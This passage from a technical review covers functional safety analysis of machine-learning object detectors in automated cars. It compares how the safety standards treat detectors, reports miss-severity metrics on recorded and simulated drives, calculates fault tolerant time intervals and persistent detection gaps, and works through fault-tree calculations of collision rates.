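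A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases. Like Burton, ISO calls the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever features of the sign and road led to the mistake. ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behaviour on their own from those that do so only in combination with others, much as an FMECA identifies single failure points.

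ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components to both standards, and BMW used it for the learned parts of its system. It shifts the focus from program code to training data and development tools, and covers the choice of AI technology, data handling, and verification. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into a target error rate for the AI component. They find that none of the three standards explains how to do this for a car that does not rely on its driver. The methods in ISO/PAS 8800 also don't vary with the integrity level, so the guidance is the same whether an analyst determines that a detector needs ASIL B or D.

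### Scores from recorded and simulated drives

Kaul and colleagues tested three published detection systems on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives annotated twice a second. They grouped the misses of each object into a track and rated the track by the highest braking demand among those misses. They call a track safe below 2 m/s², moderate from 2 to 4, critical from 4 to 6, and imminent above 6.

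The paper reports that 70 to 84 per cent of missed tracks fell in the safe zone, but its table of counts suggests a somewhat lower range. In the table, 21 to 32 per cent of missed tracks required braking of at least 4 m/s², depending on the system and on whether the object was a car or a truck. That leaves 68 to 79 per cent for the safe and moderate zones together. With either set of figures, most missed objects required little braking, so it would be wrong to treat every miss as a near-collision.

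The critical counts are also too high. Before scoring a track, Kaul and colleagues check whether the two vehicles could meet within five seconds if each accelerated, braked or swerved within set limits. The check ignores lanes and kerbs, and 98 per cent of missed tracks passed it. About 90 per cent of the critical missed car tracks lay more than 1.75 metres to the side of the car's path, typically more than 20 metres away. Kaul and colleagues therefore treat the counts as upper bounds. Across the three systems, 2,379 of 10,671 missed car tracks were critical or worse. If one in ten of those lay in the path, about 2 per cent of all missed car tracks were both in the path and critical or worse.

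A stricter check, which projects a single future path for each vehicle and tests whether their outlines overlap, cut the critical missed tracks for cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. It can overlook a vehicle that would later have turned into the path. The two counts differ by a factor of about 60, and there is no way to tell from the recordings which is closer to the truth. Both also depend on how a miss is defined. An object counts as missed if no detection lies within 2 metres of its centre, so a car reported 2.1 metres out of place gets the same score as a car not reported at all.

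BEVFusion, which combines laser and camera data, produced about a tenth as many false car tracks as the other two systems, which use only laser data. But it had a higher number of critical missed car tracks, 919 compared with 696 and 764. The comparison uses the same confidence threshold for all three systems, and a different threshold could change the order. Still, missed and false detections need separate rows, because a change that reduces one can increase the other.

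Standard accuracy scores count all objects equally, so they cannot show how severe the consequences of missing a particular object would be. Two common ones are recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of reported objects that are real. The older Tübingen metric, from a 2020 conference paper that the group posted again in December 2025, lowers a detector's score according to the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The metric multiplies the score for each image by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*).

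Volk and colleagues take their main example from KITTI, another collection of recorded drives. The detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so recall is 56 per cent and precision 100 per cent. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist in the danger zone, which brings the safety score to zero. They had raised the speeds in the scene to produce a hypothetical collision, so the example demonstrates the metric but doesn't show how often such a miss happens. On their simulated country road, by contrast, one detector had a recall of only 14 per cent but a safety score of 0.79, because an object that it hardly ever found was too far away to matter.

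EPSM refines the idea by multiplying each object's severity by a criticality between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on the time left before a collision. At 50 km/h, a stopped car 20 metres ahead is 1.4 seconds away and has a criticality of 0.96, while one 80 metres ahead is 5.8 seconds away and scores close to zero. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres always scores 1, because people on foot can change direction at once. EPSM then counts the worst miss sixteen times and the second-worst four times, so that many correct detections cannot hide one dangerous error.

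Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 simulated accidents from the DeepAccident dataset, using a statistical model that imitates a detector so that they could produce errors on purpose. In one accident, the detector misses a vehicle approaching a junction from the left. As the vehicles converge over 28 images, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. F1 can therefore fail to reflect a developing collision, but the test does not measure how often a real network makes such an error.

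All of these scores are limited because the recorded or simulated car does not react to the error. In one drive that Kaul and colleagues analysed, from the Argoverse 2 collection, BEVFusion failed to report a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking demand peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and then fell to zero, because the recorded car slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle. A car that relied on BEVFusion might have kept going, and the demand would have kept rising. Errors can also look worse than they are. The largest false speed reduction on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is faster than any car on the road travels. It could grow that large only because the recorded car never slowed down for the phantom object, so the demand for braking continued image after image.

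### One worst-case rating or a row for each situation

Since the same error can be harmless or fatal, some analysts give it a single rating based on the worst credible situation, as the Department of Defense's severity rule requires. Others split the error's worksheet row by situation and weight each new row by exposure.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) rates eight hazards of driverless vehicles in a depot separately for two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and for pedestrians being either kept out or free to walk about. An impact at 25 mph can kill, so a single worst-case rating would treat a slow vehicle in a fenced yard like one driving at 25 mph among pedestrians. With separate ratings, the operator can also see how a fence or a speed limit would change the rating.

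Werling and colleagues put numbers on the split. For a brief situation, they calculate the injury rate as

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_s \, p_b \, p_c \, p_i,$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the situation occurs per hour, $p_b$ the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, $p_c$ the probability that a collision follows, and $p_i$ the probability of injury in that collision. (Some failure-rate models have a similar term for a "potentially dangerous traffic situation".) The numbers in their examples are illustrative.

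In one example, a tree falls in front of the car about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour. If the car never reacts, severe injuries occur $6 \times 10^{-10}$ times per hour, and the analysts accept that risk without any safeguard. In another, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and there would be $2 \times 10^{-3}$ deaths per hour if the car never reacted. To meet a chosen limit of $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. A worst-case rating would put both situations in the top category, although only the second requires anything from the detector.

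An advantage of the worst-case approach is that it needs no estimate of exposure, which is often hard to make. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the example tables in ISO 26262 can give values that are too high or too low. Exposure to snow or pedestrians also changes with the season and the street. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) add that an automated car partly chooses its own exposure. A car that keeps a long distance rarely needs to brake hard, so an analyst who treats the need for hard braking as fixed may be assuming the safe driving that the analysis is supposed to establish. This objection applies to any rating lowered because of low exposure, though Warg and colleagues do not conclude that every error should get its worst-case rating.

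An exposure estimate is more trustworthy when the system itself limits the exposure. BMW's engineers found in simulation that speed was the main factor in the risk from the partly blocked lane. At higher speeds, all three types of sensor detected the vehicle later, and the collisions were more severe. The engineers then limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. Such a limit justifies a lower rating better than a survey of how people usually drive, if the function enforcing it is reliable.

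The same finding shows why average probabilities can mislead. Suppose half the encounters happen at low speed, with a 1 per cent chance of a missed reaction and a 2 per cent chance that a miss leads to injury. The other half happen at high speed, where those chances are 9 and 18 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 5 and 10 per cent, gives an injury in 0.5 per cent of encounters. The true figure is 0.82 per cent, because misses are more common at high speed, where they are also more likely to cause injury. When several of the probabilities depend on the same factor, Werling and colleagues recommend either using conservative estimates or splitting the encounters further.

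To keep the number of rows manageable, they split rows only by conditions that change the consequences, not by those that only make the dangerous behaviour more likely. They put rain in the second group. This works for the row "car brakes too little", which already includes rain's effect on the brakes, but not for the row "detector misses a car". Tyres grip less on a wet road, so the same miss can end in a collision that the car would have avoided on a dry one.

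A more serious danger is that splitting a situation can understate a severe hazard. Werling and colleagues rate the partly blocked lane S3, C3 and E2, which gives ASIL B. At 400 hours of driving a year, a car meets the situation about eight times, and ISO 26262's guidance describes E2 as a few times a year. If an analyst divides it into ten equally common situations, by speed and by how far the stopped vehicle sticks out, each occurs less than once a year, which is E1. Each row then drops to ASIL A, although the road and the car have not changed. If each new row also keeps the limit of $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, the permitted probability of failing to react rises tenfold, and so does the permitted total of deaths.

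An analyst can do this unintentionally. Werling and colleagues suggest that when the controllability class leaves out a factor that could prevent a collision, the analyst can add that factor to the definition of the situation, which lowers the situation's exposure. This is reasonable for one row whose rating is too strict, but it is the same operation as in the example above. They also point out that ISO 26262 applies the same implicit risk limit to every hazard, however many there are, although people on the road face the combined risk of all of them.

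Warg and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the limit on outcomes. They fix a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as deaths or severe injuries, and then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. If $f_{jk}$ is the frequency with which incident type $k$ leads to consequence class $j$, the requirement is

$$\sum_k f_{jk} < f_j^{\,max} \quad \text{for every class } j.$$

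An analyst gains nothing by splitting an incident type into ten or a hundred parts, because the parts together must still stay under the same limit. One example divides collisions with pedestrians and cyclists into those below and those above 10 km/h, on the assumption that severe injuries become much more likely above that speed.

The item total in a traditional FMECA offers similar protection. If the analyst splits "missed car" into ten situations and adds up the Category I rows, the total is the same as before. This protection is lost if the analyst plots and compares single rows, as the Reliability Analysis Center recommends for finding the dangerous mode. A worksheet for a learned detector therefore needs separate rows to show where a miss is dangerous and a total for each severity category to decide whether the detector is good enough. Because the same network is used in every situation,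 engineers have to develop it for the most demanding one, no matter how many of the others are harmless.

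## Simulations and calculations of how long an error can last before harm

An analyst can also run the braking calculation for a missed car backwards to find how long the miss can last before a collision becomes unavoidable. For a car approaching a stopped one at 50 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking limit as before, that time is 4.8 seconds if the miss begins 80 metres away and about 0.45 seconds if it begins 20 metres away.

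This margin is part of the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives ISO 26262's definition: the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The interval assumes that no safety mechanism acts. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides up the time that a safety mechanism has. The detection time runs from the fault until something detects it, and the reaction time runs from detection until the system is in a controlled state. Both have to fit inside the interval:

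$$T_{detect} + T_{react} \le T_{FTTI}.$$

In the 20-metre example, the interval is 0.75 seconds. The brakes use 0.3 seconds of that, which leaves 0.45 seconds to notice the error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes the same problem for a perception module that processes ten frames per second, where a frame is one image or laser scan. The car keeps moving while the error goes unnoticed, and full braking may come too late. At that frame rate, a runtime monitor would have about four frames to raise the alarm at 20 metres.

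*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) assigns a time interval to each safety goal of a car that must keep driving after a failure, and requires the entire switch to the backup to finish within that interval. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and partition such intervals but offers very little guidance on how to do so.

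The definition fits a lasting fault, such as a broken wire, better than a model error, which can come and go. A detector may miss a car once, find it, then miss it three more times before finding it again. Someone has to decide when to start timing the error and whether a single detection resets the timer. Both decisions depend on how long a gap in detections the tracker can bridge.

Defining the interval as a minimum is also a problem, because a pedestrian can step out so close to the car that even a perfect detector would not help, which makes the minimum over all situations zero. The interval is therefore useful only for a stated situation. Its end point is also uncertain. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers can record when a fault occurred, but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. In a collision with a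 stopped car, the event could begin at the impact or at the last moment when braking would have prevented it.

### Nine misses plus five

*The missing link*, by a group at the University of Waterloo and the parts maker DENSO, contains the most complete calculation of such an interval for a learned detector. It belongs to a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception, which connects a limit on crashes to a limit on a detector's errors. The template pairs a driving situation $S$ with the sequences of errors $M$ that would be dangerous in it. The probability of a crash from that pair is then

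$$P(\text{crash}, M, S) = P(\text{crash} \mid M, S)\; P(M \mid S)\; P(S).$$

The first factor is the effect probability $\beta$ for a worksheet row for a sequence of misses rather than a single miss. A better detector improves the second factor, and the third is exposure to the situation. Engineers add up the results for all pairs, plus an allowance for dangerous sequences they failed to list.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped one at 40 km/h. The neural network PointPillars detects vehicles in laser scans ten times a second. Normally the moving car brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops four metres short. If the tracker drops the stopped car, the planner treats the road as clear and may accelerate the moving car at up to 3.02 m/s². Once the tracker picks up the stopped car again, the moving car can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s².

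The group used a physical model and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that makes a crash unavoidable. In their worst case, the interruption begins when the approaching car is 19.65 metres from the stopped car and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, the car is moving at 9.4 m/s and has about 15.5 metres left, of which it needs about 15.4 to stop. If it never brakes again, it will still take more than a second to hit the stopped car.

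At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so it takes 9 + 5 = 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds, to cause the hazard. The first row of the table is the published case, and the other rows show the same calculation with one assumption changed in each.

| Assumption | Shortest dangerous interruption | Misses needed | Time from first miss |
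|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.48 s | 14 | 1.4 s |
| Car coasts instead of accelerating | 1.09 s | 20 | 2.0 s |
| Full braking at 10 m/s² | 0.99 s | 19 | 1.9 s |
| 20 frames per second | 0.48 s | 19 | 0.95 s |

A more hesitant planner or stronger brakes would add about half a second to the time an error can last before harm. The faster scanner would shorten that time, because this tracker counts frames, and nine misses at 20 frames per second take only 0.45 seconds. None of these changes affects the detector's accuracy. An interval calculated for one version of a vehicle may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the network stays the same.

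The group then estimated how often 14 misses would occur. On recorded scenes from KITTI, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in the longest approach, which lasts 55 frames, is $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ in ordinary scenes and $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each kind of scene is gives an upper bound of about one crash in 10,000 approaches.

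Almost nine-tenths of that figure comes from the crowded scenes, although the network missed slightly fewer cars there. Only 67 frames were crowded, so the margin for sampling error is larger than the measured rate. The group also assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. A car travelling at 40 km/h would make 80 approaches an hour, so the bound permits a crash about every 125 hours. Several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so the bound is not a forecast for a real car. For example, it treats any 14 misses in an approach as a crash, even two separate groups of seven that the tracker would have bridged.

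The assumption of independence is optimistic, however. The group accept it for typical cars but say that it fails for unusual ones, because a network that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in a thousand is of a kind that the network never recognises, those cars alone would cause one crash in a thousand approaches, ten times the bound.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

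A simple model shows how much depends on this assumption. Let the detector miss a car in a share $p$ of all frames, and let $r$ be the probability that another miss follows a miss. The chance that 14 given frames are all misses is

$$P_{14} = p\,r^{13}.$$

$r$ equals $p$ if misses are independent and is larger if they persist. When misses persist, the detector must also have longer stretches without errors for the overall rate to stay the same. Throughout the table, the detector misses 10 per cent of frames and the frame rate is ten per second.

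| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Chance of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.11 s | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | 0.000012 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 s | 0.00097 |
| 0.9 | 1 s | 0.025 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than $10^{12}$, although a standard accuracy test would give both detectors the same score. The 14 frames can fall anywhere in an approach, so over the 55 frames of the longest approach, a detector with $r = 0.9$ has roughly a one in eight chance of a gap long enough for a crash.

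Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, pointed out that probabilistic trackers usually treated each missed detection as independent of earlier ones, although a learned detector's errors tend to persist from frame to frame. In one KITTI scene, a detector lost a car ahead for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light.

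Suppose the tracker was 99.9 per cent sure of that car beforehand and expects to miss a real car 5 per cent of the time. If it treats the three misses as independent, its confidence that the car exists falls to

$$\frac{0.05^3 \times 0.999}{0.05^3 \times 0.999 + 0.001} \approx 0.11.$$

Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden property, "detectable", that can switch on and off. While an object is undetectable, the detector never reports it, so further misses are only weak evidence that the object is gone. If the average detection rate is the same and the property's correlation with its past state halves each frame, the confidence after three misses is 0.875, and the tracker would keep the car.

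Their tests, on ten scenes with 281 vehicles, support this only modestly. Modelling persistent misses raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 with a lightweight detector, and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. The strong detector may have left few unexplained gaps, since the tracker already allowed for vehicles hidden behind others. The best single piece of evidence for persistence is more recent. In a recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, BEVFusion failed to report a vehicle for about 16 seconds. At ten frames per second, that would be about 160 misses in a row, which independent errors could not plausibly produce.

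### Simulated gaps in detection

In a simulator, unlike a recording, the car reacts to the error, so researchers can inject gaps of chosen lengths and see which ones lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) does this with a perception error model, which replaces the sensors and the networks. The model takes the true list of objects in the simulated world and returns a flawed list, with some objects missing or displaced. The flaws can depend on time, on where an object is relative to the car, and on conditions such as fog.

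They connected the model to Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, and to the LGSVL simulator. In the main scenario, the car followed another vehicle along a straight road to a red light, with the other vehicle averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s. Misses followed the two-state pattern described above. The researchers varied the share of frames with a detection and the average time before the state changed, up to ten seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

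Detecting the other vehicle in more frames reduced collisions up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent, but made no visible difference above that. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short. A worksheet that rates a detector by its share of missed frames therefore uses the wrong measure for this scenario.

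In one of their pedestrian scenarios, by contrast, the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road and Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so no limit on detection gaps would have helped. In another, the pedestrian crossed the car's path. The error model reported the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes made the software treat them as a new object. As the probability of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. A limit on consecutive misses would have classed this error as harmless, because there was no gap in detection. Piazzoni and colleagues compare the failure with the fatal crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

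The likely reason is that the vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, so the software only needed its position. For someone crossing, the software needs an unbroken history to predict where they will be. A worksheet should therefore have a separate row for "object loses its identity", with its own frequency limit.

Gaps in an object's history also caused crashes on a simulated motorway. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested two simple controllers, an emergency brake and a cruise control that keeps its distance. They ran each of six scenarios 120 times without errors, then repeated them with errors in the object list. None of the motorway runs without errors ended in a collision, but 27.3 per cent did when the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds.

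Those collisions happened after the system had detected the vehicle again. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. An analyst who considers only the time until detection returns would therefore underestimate the effect of the gap. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without errors.

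The figure of 0.4 seconds is not a sound general fault tolerant time interval, because it is the lower limit of the gaps in that test, and longer gaps may have caused most of the crashes. It also comes from a test of one simple tracker. The tracker in *The missing link* would have bridged a gap of 0.4 seconds, or four frames, without any effect on the brakes. The emergency brake acts when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. It did so in 6.1 per cent of the error-free baseline runs, yet the lowest time to collision reported for those runs is 1.6 seconds. Noise in the estimates might explain this discrepancy, but it is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

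Unlike the previous two experiments, *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) used a real network's errors. Apollo 7.0 processed simulated camera images and laser scans with its own networks, while a search program added, moved and turned pedestrians, vehicles and animals to find scenes that Apollo perceived badly. The team generated 1,200 scenes, let the most worrying ones run on for up to 45 seconds, and found eight collisions.

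One of these involved a pedestrian whom Apollo first detected and planned around. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that did not account for them. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45 per cent of frames, or about 18 times at ten frames per second. The detections became continuous about half a second before impact and the car braked, but too late. A short gap at the wrong moment was enough for the planner to choose a dangerous path that later detections could not correct in time.

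A collision like this one is hard to describe with a single interval from fault to hazard, because the gap that caused it ended before the crash, and the same gap a second earlier might have been harmless. An analyst could still write a useful row by describing the event as "pedestrian absent from the list when the planner chooses a path", which connects the error to the decision it affects.

### Writing a limit on duration

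Engineers need a precise way to state a limit on duration, so that software can check it. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a formal language for this purpose, which they call spatio-temporal perception logic. It can refer to objects, their positions, and the time or number of frames between two events. One of their requirements says that an object must not vanish immediately after it appears:

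$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\Big(\big(\odot_w \forall c.\; a \neq c\big) \Rightarrow \Box\big((\tau - x \le 1 \,\wedge\, \mathcal{F} - x \le 2) \Rightarrow \exists b.\; a = b\big)\Big)$$

The formula applies to every object $a$ in every frame $x$. If no object in the previous frame had the same identity as $a$, then $a$ is new, and every frame that comes at most two frames and at most one second after $x$ must contain an object $b$ with the same identity as $a$. The box means "in this and every later frame", the circled dot means "in the previous frame, if there is one", and $\tau - x$ and $\mathcal{F} - x$ are the seconds and frames since $x$.

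The researchers applied the formula to six KITTI images, taken at 25 frames per second, and the output of a detector called SqueezeDet. The output broke the rule because the first image contains a pedestrian numbered 4 and the second contains no object with that number. Judging by the positions of the boxes, this pedestrian is still there but is now numbered 3, and the detection previously numbered 3 is the one that disappeared. The check found a real missing detection but attributed it to the wrong object, because it depends on correct numbering from the tracker.

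The formula also has a more serious limitation for rating missed objects, because it covers only objects that the detector has reported at least once. If the network never detects a stopped car, the rule is still satisfied. To catch that case, engineers have to apply the rule to annotated recordings, where they know which objects were really there. For the car in *The missing link*, they might require at least one detection in any nine successive frames, so that the tracker never drops the stopped car. Burton's requirement of one correct detection in every $N$ images has the same form, and calculating the interval gives a value for $N$.

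Small differences in wording can greatly change what such a requirement allows. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a relaxed rule that the detector must classify an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. If engineers apply this rule to every five consecutive frames, it forbids two errors in a row. If they apply it as an average of 80 per cent over a ten-second approach, the detector may fail in 20 consecutive frames, which is more than enough to cause the crash in the stopped-car example.

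### Longer memory and longer-lived ghosts

Making the tracker hold on to lost objects for longer can reduce the danger from gaps. If the tracker in the stopped-car example waited for 20 misses instead of nine, a crash would need 25 consecutive misses. With independent errors at a rate of 10 per cent, the chance of a long enough run would fall from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-25}$. If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, it would fall only from 0.025 to 0.008. The longer memory therefore reduces the risk by a much smaller factor when errors persist, which is also when a crash is more likely.

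The tracker would also hold false objects, often called ghosts, for 20 frames instead of nine. Short-lived ghosts are already a problem. Ganiuly and colleagues found that inserting a ghost obstacle on the motorway triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the ghost lasted less than 0.3 seconds. A car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² for as long as a ghost stays on its list loses 7 km/h in 0.3 seconds, which a following driver could probably cope with. If the tracker holds the ghost for another 0.9 seconds, the car loses 28 km/h in total.

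Even for a real object, the held position goes out of date. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² during a 0.9-second gap and the tracker uses a constant speed for it, by the end of the gap the estimated speed is 19 km/h too high and the estimated position is 2.4 metres too far ahead. Bridging a gap is safest for an object whose movement is easy to predict, such as a car that has already stopped.

Engineers can suppress ghosts by requiring an obstacle to appear in several successive frames before the emergency brake acts. In the study by Ganiuly and colleagues, a three-frame rule cut false braking by 63.7 per cent. But the rule also delays braking for real obstacles, by 0.2 seconds after the first detection at ten frames per second. The pedestrian in the Apollo case became continuously visible only half a second before impact. If the system detects an obstacle only intermittently, the delay may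 be much longer, because every miss restarts the count.

Motro and Ghosh tried to avoid this trade-off by tracking false objects too. In one of their scenes, the detector mistook a group of objects (a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles) for a vehicle, with a confidence of only 0.15. In their simplified example, a tracker that treats four such reports as independent calculates a 99.8 per cent probability that the vehicle exists. Their own tracker keeps the object on its list but also estimates the probability that it is false. For this estimate, they assumed that false objects rarely move and tend to vanish when viewed from a different angle.

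This improved tracking far more than modelling persistent misses did, raising the tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the lightweight one. But a stopped car straight ahead also stays still, and the approaching car sees it from almost the same angle all the way. The two clues that separate ghosts from vehicles are therefore weakest when mistaking a real vehicle for a ghost would be most dangerous. Such a mistake would barely change an overall tracking score, so a worksheet needs evidence from stopped cars in particular.

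### Injected errors and real ones

The simulations show convincingly that an error's duration can determine whether it causes harm, but they give much weaker evidence about how often real errors last that long. Piazzoni and colleagues designed their error models by hand to explore a range of gap lengths. They recommend learning such models from the output of real perception systems, but their experiments do not require this. Ganiuly and colleagues chose errors that imitate deliberate attacks on a laser scanner, in which an attacker may place an object to cause a lasting error. Weather and unusual vehicles also cause lasting errors, but probably with a different mix of durations.

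*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has the same limitation. In its simulations, permanent errors increased the odds of an accident more than intermittent ones did, with an odds ratio of 3.86. Missed objects and blind regions were the most harmful kinds of error. Companies have also reported missed detections on real roads, but the reports do not include how far the cars drove or how often they met each situation. The paper therefore concludes that its estimates cannot be compared quantitatively with the incident reports.

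Running the real network inside a simulator, as Pham and colleagues did, removes the need to invent the gaps in detection, but it adds a different uncertainty because the network's input is simulated. In half of their 300 main test scenes with camera and laser combined, Apollo detected pedestrians in less than about 30 per cent of frames on average. Baidu runs commercial taxis with this software, so it probably performs better on real streets. The simulator could not supply the radar data that Apollo normally uses, and Pham and colleagues note that rain and surface materials affect real laser scans in ways that simulators may not reproduce. The search also favoured unusual scenes.

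Recorded drives could supply the missing numbers. Engineers could run a detector on them, measure the length of every gap for cars in the vehicle's path, and feed those gaps into a simulator in place of invented ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a gap of 14 frames occurs in fewer than one approach in 10,000, they would have to examine about 30,000 independent approaches and find no such gap. At 80 approaches an hour, that is 375 hours of annotated recordings. If they retrained the network, they could reuse the recordings but would have to measure the gaps again.

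## Fault trees and failure-rate chains with machine-learning error rates

To estimate how often crashes will happen, an analyst needs to know how long a missed detection must last to cause one, how often misses that long occur, how often there is something to hit, and how often the rest of the car fails to prevent the crash. Analysts can combine these frequencies in a fault tree. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, Jahanian (2025) traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system.

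A fault tree starts with a failure of the whole system, the top event, and works down to basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. If two input events are independent and have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the output probability is $ab$ for an AND gate and $a + b - ab$ for an OR gate, which is close to $a + b$ when $a$ and $b$ are small.

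A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just sufficient to cause the top event. In an FMECA, a cut set with only one event is called a single failure point. Jahanian's example is an industrial shutdown system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets of two events each, but one of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for 98 per cent of the system's failure frequency.

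The failure mode in each FMECA row becomes a basic event in the fault tree, and its rate becomes the event's frequency. The analyst leaves out $\beta$ because the other inputs to the AND gates replace it. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a worksheet and a fault tree for a model that advises physicians. The worksheet scores "faulty model prediction" caused by a non-robust model at 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection. The product is 240, the highest in the model's table. In the fault tree, an AND gate joins the faulty output with the physicians' failure to notice it. The worksheet scores are only ranks, so the tree needs actual probabilities instead.

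These probabilities also need the right units. Multiplying two hourly rates gives a number per hour squared, which is not a rate of anything. Jahanian gives the frequency of a cut set as

$$W = \sum_i w_i \prod_{k \neq i} q_k,$$

where $w_i$ is how often event $i$ begins and $q_k$ is the probability that event $k$ is already present. An enabling condition, such as a share of driving time, has a probability but no frequency. If only one event in the cut set has a frequency, the formula reduces to that frequency multiplied by the other events' probabilities.

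### From wrong images to collisions per hour

A detector that processes 20 images a second and misses an object in 1 per cent of them makes 720 misses an hour. Misses tend to come in runs, so suppose each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. The average run is then five images long, and there are 144 runs an hour. If a collision requires 20 misses in a row, or one second of misses, only $0.8^{19}$ of the runs, about 1.4 per cent, are long enough, which is about 2.1 runs an hour.

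Most of these do no harm because nothing is in the way. Suppose the car approaches a stopped vehicle 12 times an hour, and a long miss is dangerous during three seconds of each approach. This adds up to 1 per cent of driving time. Suppose also that a separate emergency brake, with its own radar, fails to act once in a thousand times. With $N$ images an hour, an error rate $p$, a probability $r$ that a miss follows a miss, $n$ misses needed, a share of time $s$ in the dangerous situation and a probability $b$ that the backup fails, the collision rate is

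$$H = N p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,n-1}\, s\, b \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour.}$$

The table combines this chain with two hardware failures in a small fault tree. The main computer stops working $10^{-5}$ times an hour, and the brakes fail $10^{-7}$ times an hour. The car can stop safely if either happens when no vehicle is ahead. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Collisions per hour |
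|---|---|---|
| Long miss, stopped vehicle ahead, emergency brake does not act | 2.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Main computer stops, stopped vehicle ahead, emergency brake does not act | $10^{-5}$ × 0.01 × 0.001 | $10^{-10}$ |
| Brakes fail, stopped vehicle ahead | $10^{-7}$ × 0.01 | $10^{-9}$ |

An OR gate adds the three rows. The detector accounts for more than 99.99 per cent of the total. That total is about 2,000 times the road target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour that *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* cites. For a single wrong image, the tree gives a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, and engineers could measure or at least bound each of its factors.

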